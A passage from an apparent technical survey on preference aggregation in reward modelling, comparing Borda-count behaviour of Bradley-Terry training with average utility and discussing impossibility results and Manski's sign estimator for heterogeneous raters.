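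The margin is so small that a developer would need about 100,000 comparisons between medium and another length before medium's lead over 50% was twice the typical sampling error. If type C valued medium summaries at 0.9 instead of 1, medium would come last by Borda count too. The fitted scores are 0 for short and long and 0.013 for medium. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three lengths that start out equally likely, the trained model would write medium summaries 36% of the time. Training on average utility would have reduced that to under 2%.

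These scores reproduce all three win rates exactly, so the data give no hint of a problem. A population of identical people with only a faint liking for medium summaries would have produced the same labels. (Comparisons from anonymous raters can't reveal average utility in general, whatever the loss.)

The narrow margin depends on how noisy the raters are. If everyone always picked the summary they valued more, and type C chose at random between short and long, medium would beat each of the other two 67% of the time, giving it a Borda count of 67% against 42% for each of them. Doubling all the utilities, which reduces the noise without eliminating it, gives medium a win rate of 59%.

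Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why this happens. When raters make no errors, an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. Medium wins because it is type C's first choice and everyone else's second. Type A values long summaries at 4, but the result would be the same if that value were 1.1, because type A's ranking would not change.

They also prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, Borda count ranks answers by average utility if the gap between a person's utility for an answer and the population's average for it has the same distribution for every answer and is independent from one answer to the next. The condition fails when some answers divide people more than others. In the summary example, everyone values a medium summary at 1, while the utility of a long summary ranges from 0 to 4.

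To check the theory, Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. An option above 0.8 had a utility of either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility still equaled its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks a risky option at 0.9 equal to a safe one at 0.4.

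Shirali and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation of DPO. They arranged 40 answers in a circle and gave each of three equally common types of rater a favourite, with the favourites ten places apart. Average utility was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO favoured answers near the middle one.

### When favouring compromise is a virtue

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding breadth of acceptance over depth of support. A developer may want that, for example when everyone has to get the same summary. A short summary gives two thirds of people nothing they value, while a medium one gives everybody something. Average utility does not account for how evenly the benefits are spread. It also lets a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

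Critics usually object that Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This matters most when an assistant could ask the user which length they want. Compromise is also a poor aim when one group's need is much greater than another's inconvenience, as with the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants.

But Borda count doesn't always favour the inoffensive answer. With only two answers there is no middle option, and Borda count ranks the one with the higher win rate first. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone values answer 1 at 0.5. Answer 2 is worth 1 to 90% of people, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. Answer 2 wins 56% of the time, although its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for answer 1. The offended minority choose answer 1 almost every time, but because they are only 10% of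 people, they can't change the win rate by more than 10 percentage points.

### The ranking depends on which answers meet

An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. When everyone shares one utility function, this doesn't affect the ranking, because a better answer does better in any comparison. When people differ, the developer's choice of answers to compare can decide which answer ranks first, even with unlimited data.

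Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types. Type A values answers 1 and 2 at 6 and 1, and type B values them at 3 and 9. Answer 2 has the higher average utility, 5 against 4.5, and beats answer 1 by the thinnest of margins, with a win rate of 50.2%. Now add a third answer that both types value at 2. It is nobody's favourite, but answer 1 beats it 86% of the time and answer 2 only 63%, because type A would rather have the third answer than answer 2. If all three are equally common in the data, answer 1 now has a Borda count of 62% and answer 2 has 55%. (Both figures count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie.)

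A small share of such comparisons can be enough to reverse the ranking. If both types of rater value the third answer at 4 instead of 2, the reward model ranks answer 2 above answer 1 when the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but below answer 1 when it makes up 4%. Average utility is the same in both cases.

In a Borda election, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

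To see how often sampling could matter with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated each question's options as answers and respondents' political leanings as rater types, and inferred each group's utilities from how often its members chose each option. Starting with all options equally common, they then looked for the smallest change in sampling that would alter the Borda ranking.

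Some change in how often each option is sampled would alter the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. With four equally sampled options, moving 23% to one of them would raise its share from 25% to 48%. In the other 80% of questions, no choice of sampling would have changed the ranking. This happens when, for every pair of options, one does better than the other against all possible opponents.

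In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. Average utility ranked "not at all likely", the top choice of Republicans, first. Moving 20% of the sampling probability changed which option Borda count ranked first.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Survey respondents described themselves and were not asked to compare the options. The utilities are only as accurate as the formula used to derive them from shares, and grouping people by party hides disagreement within each party. The search also looked for the most damaging change in sampling, which a developer would not make by accident. Shirali and colleagues add that Borda count and average utility agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often answered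 alike. The analysis makes it plausible that sampling affects a minority of rankings, but provides little evidence of how large that minority is in preference data for language models.

### Near-duplicate answers

Developers usually get the answers for comparison by sampling from a language model. Such models repeat themselves, so ten samples may contain seven rewordings of one answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of rewordings often depends more on the sampling than on anyone's preferences, yet it changes the mix of answers that each answer is compared with, and therefore the ranking.

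In the last example with two types, suppose a developer samples 49 versions of answer 1, 49 of answer 2 and two of the third answer, and raters treat all versions of an answer alike. Answer 2 then comes first, but adding three more versions of the third answer to the sample puts answer 1 first.

Deleting exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to define. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, set two requirements for a reward model when a near-duplicate answer is added to the data. The near-duplicate should get nearly the same score as the original, and the other answers' scores should barely change. The three researchers show that ordinary Bradley-Terry training fails to meet these requirements, and propose a reweighted loss that meets them.

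Their method represents each answer as a point in space, so that similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. The loss for each comparison is then multiplied by the weights of both answers:

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

plus a small weighted penalty on squared scores. If two very different answers each have a weight of one half, adding a paraphrase of one leaves that answer and its paraphrase with a combined weight of about one half. They count together roughly as one answer did before.

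The proof assumes that win rates change only gradually across the space. This is reasonable when answers differ in style, but less so when they differ only by the word "not" or a wrong dose. The developer also has to choose the space and the distance measure, and different choices give different weights. The method makes the ranking stable against paraphrases, but the result is still a kind of Borda count and can depart from average utility.

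### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule. The reward model is then trained only on which answer won, not on whether it won 55% or 95% of the labels. Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

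The two rules can produce different winners. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 44% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Answer A beats each of the others with 51% of the vote, so it wins under the Copeland rule, although 49% of people rank it last. B gets 49% against A and 95% against C, so its Borda count is 72%, compared with 51% for A, and ordinary training would put B first.

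A majority vote also exaggerates small margins. In the summary example, medium beats both other lengths with 50.3% of the vote. With enough raters per pair, medium would win every majority label, and its score would grow without limit unless training penalized large scores. A policy trained on that score could write almost nothing but medium summaries.

With few raters per pair, the effect is weaker. If 70% of the population prefers an answer, a majority of three random raters prefers it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84% of the time. Most datasets therefore fall between the two rules, and those with one rater per pair follow Borda count. (Majority contests can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no ranking agrees with all of them.)

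### When the fit overrules unanimous raters

With unrestricted scores, a reward model always respects unanimity. If every person values one answer above another, the preferred answer does better against every opponent, so its Borda count is higher. A real reward model's scores all come from the same parameters, so they can't be set independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

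The result applies to linear rewards, where each answer has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to training only the final layer of a language model and keeping the other layers frozen. Every rater also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features, so the failure occurs even though the features can express every rater's tastes. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses.

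Four answers are enough to show the problem, in an example similar to one in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Suppose two thirds of raters always choose the more detailed answer, and one third always choose the simpler one.

| Answer | Detail | Simplicity | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 0.45 |
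| D | 5 | −5 | 0.88 |

Everyone prefers A to B, since A is slightly better on both detail and simplicity. Raters split two to one on each of the other five pairs. If raters compare all six pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with a weight of 0.04 on detail and −0.14 on simplicity. The fitted reward model ranks A below B because it penalises simplicity, which no rater dislikes.

The five disputed pairs cause this. Scores of around 0.5 for C and 0.9 for D fit them best, and with only two weights to adjust, the model gets close to those scores by making simplicity count against an answer. The unanimous pair has little influence because A and B are so similar. Any moderate weights would predict a win rate close to 50% for that pair, so getting the order wrong adds very little to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Large gaps in score increase the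 loss when raters disagree, so the fit reserves them for comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

A linear reward cannot produce some rankings, whatever loss it is trained with. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three answers described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order but not in the other four orders, so the middle answer can never come first, even if every rater likes it best.

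Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. But more flexible models require larger counterexamples. Theirs uses four answers for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. A more flexible model would avoid this failure on the four answers above.

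Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real answers are far from meeting this condition, but a developer could get closer to it by choosing or reweighting pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues change the training instead. They let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula, but penalise these deviations and any unanimous or majority preference that the linear part gets wrong. Only the linear part can score new answers. On a real dataset with labels from individual raters, the linear part violated 16% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

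How much of this applies to a large reward model is uncertain. Developers often train the internal layers too, so the features can change to fit the labels. A network with billions of parameters can probably give the answers in its training data almost any scores, which would bring its ranking of them close to the Borda ranking. Raters in a large, varied pool also rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy consider their results more relevant when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because one answer may well be better by every principle. For a large network, the greater risk is with answers that no rater has seen, because their scores depend on what the network learned from other comparisons and the Borda theorem gives no guarantee about them.

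## Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

Borda count can rank answers differently from average utility. Several groups of researchers have proved that no training method can, in general, recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. How much this limit matters depends on whether average utility is a good target.

### The case for average utility

The main argument comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, such as a 50% chance of a long answer and a 50% chance of a short one. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf, ranks lotteries by expected utility. He also assumed that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the planner's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities for it, plus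 a constant.

Suppose answer A is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, B is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and C is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss between A and B gives both people an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between C and the coin toss. The planner must then be indifferent too, and so must value C at the average of A and B. A planner who gave C a bonus for treating people equally would violate the assumptions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) sketches a general proof along these lines, and mentions that a mistake in Harsanyi's proof led others to publish new ones.

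The theorem does not determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities is meaningful. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten would not change the planner's choices. Aouad and colleagues outline a version that requires the planner to treat people symmetrically, which gives an unweighted sum. They also acknowledge that Harsanyi's utilities describe lotteries, while theirs describe definite answers.

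*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes another condition, that everyone must hold the same beliefs. Two raters who want the same thing may still disagree about an answer if one expects its medical advice to work and the other expects it to fail.

Shirali and colleagues make a separate argument from the fact that even unlimited comparisons from one person determine only the gaps between that person's utilities. A ranking of answers therefore shouldn't change if someone's utilities all rise by the same amount. Suppose Ana values A and B at 3 and 1, while Ben values them at 0 and 1. The sum favours A by 3 to 2, but ranking by the worst-off person's utility favours B by 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both of Ben's utilities changes none of his choices. The sum still favours A, by 8 to 7, but the ranking by the worst-off person's utility switches to A, by 3 to 1.

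Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. The proof covers rules that score an answer using only people's utilities for that answer. Borda count also gives a stable ranking, but the proof doesn't cover it because an answer's Borda score also depends on the other answers.

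### Objections and replies

Adding up people's utilities assumes that one point means the same for everyone. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) notes that economists and moral philosophers have long been sceptical of comparing utilities between people, because no universal scale exists. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point gap between two answers means that a person picks the one they prefer 73% of the time, so the size of a point depends on how consistently that person chooses. If Ana reads carefully and Ben skims, Ana's choices will imply larger utility gaps even if both care equally about the answers.

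Money is one possible common scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much a rater would pay to replace one answer with another. They suggest dividing each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of that rater's amounts, so that a rater who names large sums doesn't count for more. But this also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. This matters less for Whitfill and Slocum, whose target is the developer's own preference, than for a developer who wants to serve a population.

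A better reply is that choosing one policy for many people requires some comparison between them, whether or not the developer makes it openly. Borda count also compares people, since it treats moving up one place in one person's ranking as equal to moving up one place in another's. A developer who uses average utility at least makes explicit how one person's gains are weighed against another's, so critics can dispute the weighting.

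The second objection is that a few people with extreme preferences could dominate. One remedy is to limit the range of utilities. If every utility must lie between 0 and 1, one person can outweigh nine others only if those nine care, on average, less than a ninth as much. But people can still exaggerate within that range. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The rule records only which side each person takes on each question, so it also ignores how strongly people sincerely care.

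A third objection concerns fairness. Harsanyi also argued for utilitarianism by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that the philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that society should maximise the welfare of the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

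Average utility is therefore one defensible target among several. Choosing a more egalitarian target would not make single comparisons more informative, because these comparisons can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

### Two populations with the same win rate

The identification problem arises even with two answers and the standard Bradley-Terry formula. In the first population below, nobody has a preference. In the second, two thirds of people mildly prefer A and one third strongly prefer B.

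| Population | Share of people | Utility of A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All | 0 | 50% |
| Second | Two thirds | 1 | 73.1% |
| Second | One third | −3.23 | 3.8% |

The second population's win rate for A is two thirds of 73.1% plus one third of 3.8%, which is 50%. Its average utility gap is (2 × 1 − 3.23)/3, or about −0.41, so B is the better answer on average. In the first population, the average gap is zero.

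If each label comes from a new, anonymous person, the labels from both populations look like fair coin tosses. A training method that always chose B after an even split would be right for the second population. But it would be wrong if A and B were swapped, so that two thirds prefer B by 1 and one third prefer A by 3.23. The labels would still look like fair coin tosses, but A would be better by 0.41 on average.

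The problem also arises when the split is uneven. Shirali and colleagues adapt a construction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang to keep the win rate at 67% while changing the preferences behind it. If everyone chooses A 67% of the time, the average utility gap is 0.69. If half the population chooses A 97% of the time and the other half 37%, the win rate is the same but the average gap is 1.41. The win rate correctly shows that A is better on average, but not by how much, which affects how far training should move the policy.

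### What the impossibility results assume

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an early version of the result for raters who never make errors. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to Bradley-Terry raters. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any rule under which the probability of choosing one option over another changes continuously with the difference in their utilities.

One of Shirali and colleagues' proofs concentrates a population's preference in a small minority. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1 point of utility, so A wins 73% of comparisons. If 999 in every 1,000 people were instead indifferent and the remaining person's preference were 1,000 times as strong, the average gap would still be 1 point, but A's win rate would fall to 50.05%. If that person preferred B just as strongly, A's win rate would be 49.95%. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take millions of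 labels, and a smaller minority with a stronger preference would require even more. So no fixed number of labels is enough for every population, even when average utility affects the win rate.

Limiting the strength of preferences rules out the dilution argument, but comparisons still don't reveal average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) keeps all utilities between 0 and 1. In its construction, a small minority values a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and the others at a small positive amount, chosen so that every comparison splits evenly.

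Suppose the minority is 5% of people and a utility gap of 1 produces a 99.3% win rate. The small amount of utility that the majority gets from each of the other answers is then 0.021. The special answer has an average utility of 0.050, against 0.020 for the others, but the labels contain no information about which answer is special. With 100 answers, a random guess would find it 1% of the time. The limit on utilities does cap the average utility a method can lose, which Gölz and colleagues measure as distortion.

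These results have four premises:

- The developer can't link several labels to the same person.
- The labels record choices and nothing else.
- The population may have any mixture of utilities.
- The chance of choosing an answer is not a linear function of the utility gap.

The first premise fits public voting sites better than paid labelling. LM Arena, where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in early 2024, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). By contrast, InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked answers to an average of about 800 prompts each. In paid datasets like this, labels are anonymous because the training method ignores who gave them.

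Dropping a premise can make average utility identifiable. Aiyer and Shao use repeated comparisons by the same person, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time anonymous raters take to choose. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's deviations from the average are symmetric, and change the training loss.

A related problem remains even when the model serves only one person. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and a rival that slightly improves the answers to two other prompts. The rival wins two comparisons out of three, although the medical correction matters far more. They prove that if each choice shows only which answer is better, and not by how much, choices between answers to the same prompt can't settle such trade-offs in general. Bradley-Terry training estimates the strength of a preference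 from how often an answer wins, but most datasets contain only one label for each pair.

### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues work out whose preferences the standard fit neglects. They use a linear reward, as in the earlier example with detail and simplicity, and give each person $i$ a vector $\theta_i$ of weights on the features. For a pair of answers whose features differ by $X$, the person's utility gap is $X \cdot \theta_i$. A single weight vector $\hat\theta$ that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss must satisfy

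$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot\hat\theta)\,X\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot\theta_i)\,X\big]$$

If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard identity (Stein's lemma) turns each side into an average slope of the logistic curve multiplied by a weight vector. The result is

$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\theta_i\big], \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sigma(X\cdot\theta_i)\big(1-\sigma(X\cdot\theta_i)\big)\Big]$$

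The fitted vector is a weighted mean of people's vectors, but the target is the unweighted mean. The weight $w_i$ is the variance of person $i$'s choices, averaged over pairs. It is highest, at 0.25, for someone who chooses at random, and close to zero for someone who is nearly always certain.

Suppose the utility gaps between answers have a standard deviation of 1 point for one rater and 4 points for another. Their weights are 0.21 and 0.09. The second rater's preferences are four times as strong but pull the fit only 1.8 times as hard. Making them stronger still would add little, since the pull levels off at 1.9 times. (Aouad and colleagues write that the fit ignores people with the strongest preferences in the limit. That overstates the effect: the weight tends to zero, but the product of weight and preference doesn't.)

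This does no harm if people with strong preferences want the same things as people with weak ones. It biases the fit when the strength of a preference is correlated with its direction, as in Aouad and colleagues' simplest example, where 70% of people prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by a larger amount.

| Minority's preference for B | Average utility of A minus B | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
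| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% |

A reward model scores A above B in every row, although B has the higher average utility. Even if the minority always chose B, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons, because the majority makes up 70% of raters and chooses A 73.1% of the time. If the majority were smaller than 68.4%, a minority that chose B consistently enough could reverse the ranking, as the one-third minority nearly does in the two-population example.

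The minority's power also depends on how strongly the majority prefers A. If the majority preferred A by only 0.1 points, they would choose it 52.5% of the time, and a minority of 5% could make B win by always choosing it. So comparisons do carry some information about strength of preference, because people with weak preferences choose almost at random and those with strong preferences then determine the result.

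The same point applies to the college-aid example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which most students would rather not read about Pell Grants. Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 1 point of utility from an answer that mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 5. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.2. If nobody makes errors, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, that answer wins only 20% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry raters would choose it in 41%, still less than half. If the well-off students lost only 0.1 points, Bradley-Terry raters would choose it in 58%. So a minor inconvenience to the majority can outweigh a large benefit to the minority in comparisons only if the majority notices it fairly consistently.

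The college-aid example may also involve composition bias. If the company wants to serve all students, not just its own customers, low-income students have too few votes as well as too little weight per vote.

### When win rates do track average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Borda count matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers. Random misjudgements may meet this condition, but tastes probably don't. They may not be independent, because one dislike can lower a person's utility for many answers at once. They may not be identically distributed either, because some answers divide people more than others, as advice about Pell Grants divides students more than a list of application deadlines does.

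For the linear reward with normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues find a different condition, which they call stringent. It applies when the features are independent and have equal variance. Each person's deviation from the average weight vector can be split into a part parallel to that vector and a part perpendicular to it. The fit points in the right direction if, among people with the same parallel part, the perpendicular part is equally likely to point either way.

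A population can be symmetric overall and still fail this test. Suppose half the raters put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on humour, while the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on humour. The average weights are 1 on detail and 0 on humour. The standard fit nevertheless gives humour a positive weight, 23% as large as the one on detail, because the raters who like humour have weaker preferences overall and so have more influence on the fit.

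A linear link between utility and choice would remove the problem for any population. Suppose each extra point of utility raised the chance of choosing an answer by 10 percentage points. The win rate would then be 50% plus 10 percentage points for each point of average utility gap. The second population would choose A 45.9% of the time instead of 50%. Gölz and colleagues trace the idea to a voting model in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility, so counting votes adds up utilities.

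No straight line can relate every utility gap to a choice probability, because probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps. At a gap of 1, the curve gives 73% and the line with the same slope at zero gives 75%. At a gap of 3, the curve gives 95% and the line gives 125%. If raters typically pick their favourite 80% of the time, as the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, the typical gap is 1.4, where the line gives 85%. A linear link might therefore be a tolerable approximation for typical pairs, but it is least accurate for the strong preferences that cause the problem.

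Even a linear link would help only if the probability of choosing an answer reflected how much the difference between the answers matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two corrections as equally valuable. In their data, a model trained on the amounts raters would pay predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained by DPO on choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected, because DPO doesn't train a model to predict amounts of money.

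## A different loss for anonymous comparisons

No training method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons for every population, but a method can do so when the population's disagreements are symmetric. Suppose that for every person who favours answer A over B by 2 points more than average, someone else favours it by 2 points less than average, and likewise for every other amount. The majority on each pair then prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator relies on this. It trains a reward model to score the majority's preferred answer higher on each pair, regardless of how large the majority is.

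### Why a symmetric majority is right

Let $t$ be the average utility of A minus that of B. Take two people whose own utility gaps are $t+d$ and $t-d$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their average chance of choosing A is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(t+d)+\sigma(t-d)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(d+t)-\sigma(d-t)\big]$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$. The logistic curve always rises, so the last bracket is positive when $t$ is positive and negative when $t$ is negative. If the whole population consists of such pairs of people, A wins more than half of its comparisons with B exactly when A has the higher average utility. The argument would work for any rising choice curve that is symmetric about 50%.

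A population of two equally large types is symmetric, since one type lies as far above the average as the other lies below it. A population is also symmetric if its weights on an answer's features follow a normal distribution, a standard assumption in economists' models of consumer choice. Symmetry also holds under the condition that Siththaranjan and colleagues gave for Borda count to match average utility, because the difference between two independent draws from one distribution is always symmetric. The sign estimator therefore works in every population that meets their condition, and in many others.

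### Counting labels in the wrong order

The loss is

$$L_{\text{sign}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the other one. Each label contributes −1 if the scores put the two answers in the rater's order and +1 if they don't. When 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, any scores that put A first give an average loss of −0.46, whether A leads by 0.1 points or by 10. The log loss, by contrast, is lowest when A leads by exactly one point.

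With a single pair of answers, both losses put the majority's choice first. Their rankings can differ when one set of scores has to cover many pairs. In an earlier example, adding an unpopular third answer made Bradley-Terry training rank answer 1 above answer 2, although answer 2 has the higher average utility and beats answer 1 with 50.2% of the vote. The sign loss still puts answer 2 first, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two.

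The log loss also fails on the earlier population with differing tastes for detail and humour, where the standard fit gives humour a positive weight although its average weight is zero. The fitted weights point 13 degrees away from the average weights, which puts about 7% of pairs in the wrong order. In every pair, a majority prefers the more detailed answer, however funny the other one is, so the sign loss is lowest when humour has no weight.

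A developer could get a similar result by collecting many labels for each pair and training on the majority's choice. The sign estimator needs only one label per pair, because the reward model pools information from pairs with similar features.

This loss recovers the order of the scores but not their scale. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this matters little, because the order fixes the direction of the average weights, and multiplying every score by the same number has the same effect on the policy as changing the penalty $\beta$. With a more flexible reward model, the missing information matters. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 2 rank three answers in the same order as 0, 1.9 and 2, but with $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would give the middle answer 12% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

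### Lopsided disagreement

Aouad and colleagues assume that, for each answer taken separately, people's deviations from its average utility are symmetric. This is not quite enough, because the proof needs the difference between two answers' deviations to be symmetric. Suppose two answers have the same average utility and there are three equally common types of rater.

| Type | Deviation for answer 1 | Deviation for answer 2 | Difference | Chance of choosing answer 1 |
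|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | 88% |

Each answer's deviations are symmetric (−1, 0 and 1), but the differences between their deviations are not, and answer 1 wins only 47% of the time. Answer 1 could be up to 0.16 points better on average and still lose the majority. The fix is to assume that for every type of person there is an equally common type whose deviations are reversed for all answers at once. The paper's theorem for weighted sums of features already assumes this.

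A more serious problem is that real disagreements may be lopsided. In the college-aid example, mentioning Pell Grants is better on average but wins only 41% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks that answer lower, as the standard method does. Symmetry would require another fifth of students whom the information hurts about as much as it helps the low-income fifth, and there is no reason to expect such a group. Medical errors and offensive jokes probably produce the same pattern, in which a few people are strongly affected and most are hardly affected at all.

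The sign estimator also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard training. In that example, a 30% minority strongly prefers B but the majority chooses A, so both methods choose A even though B has higher average utility. The new loss prevents differences in preference strength on one pair from distorting the ranking of another, but it can't help when the majority prefers the option with lower average utility.

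Labels can show that the assumption is false. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, disagreement can't be symmetric on all three pairs, because average utilities can't form a cycle. But the assumption can also fail without a cycle. In the example with three lengths of summary, the majorities form no cycle, yet they favour the length with the lowest average utility. Aiyer and Shao avoid the assumption, but they have to ask each person to compare the same pair several times.

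### The price in data

Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the fitted weights and the average weights shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of labels, apart from logarithmic factors. The error in most familiar estimates, such as a poll's, shrinks faster, as one over the square root. Methods that try to estimate the whole distribution of preferences can be far slower because their rate worsens with every added feature. With ten features, their error might shrink only as one over the tenth root.

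| Error falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 4 times | 100 times |
| Cube root | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Tenth root | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The step in the loss explains the cube root. Suppose the fitted weights point in a direction that is wrong by a small angle $\alpha$. This reverses the order of only a small share of pairs, roughly proportional to $\alpha$. Those pairs are also nearly tied in average utility, so their majorities are only slightly above 50%, again by an amount roughly proportional to $\alpha$. The wrong direction therefore raises the expected loss by about $\alpha^2$. Meanwhile, the comparison between the two directions depends on the roughly $n\alpha$ labels that belong to reversed pairs, and chance moves their average contribution by about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. Leaving out constants, the data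 can rule out the wrong direction when

$$\alpha^2 > \sqrt{\alpha/n}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad \alpha > n^{-1/3}$$

If feature differences point equally often in every direction, an error of one degree reverses one pair in 180. Only about 560 of 100,000 labels then help determine whether to correct the error, and those labels are close to coin tosses. Under a smooth loss, every label's contribution changes a little when the weights move. Chance then accounts for only about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, and the same calculation gives the square-root rate.

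The proof also requires that the data include many pairs with similar features and that, in every direction, some people lie fairly close to the average. A symmetric population can still require a lot of data if it consists entirely of groups far from the average. In the example where answer 2 wins 50.2% of the time, a developer using only direct comparisons of the two answers would need more than 200,000 labels before answer 2's lead was twice the typical sampling error.

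Charles Manski introduced this loss to econometrics in 1975 as the maximum score estimator. Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, calls the sign estimator a repurposing of Manski's. Manski wanted to predict yes-or-no choices without assuming a particular distribution for the random influences on them. It is enough that these influences are equally likely to push either way, whatever the observed features (*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, 2018). In the sign estimator, a person's deviation from the average is one of those influences. Kim and Pollard, in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990), established the maximum score estimator's cube-root rate of convergence.

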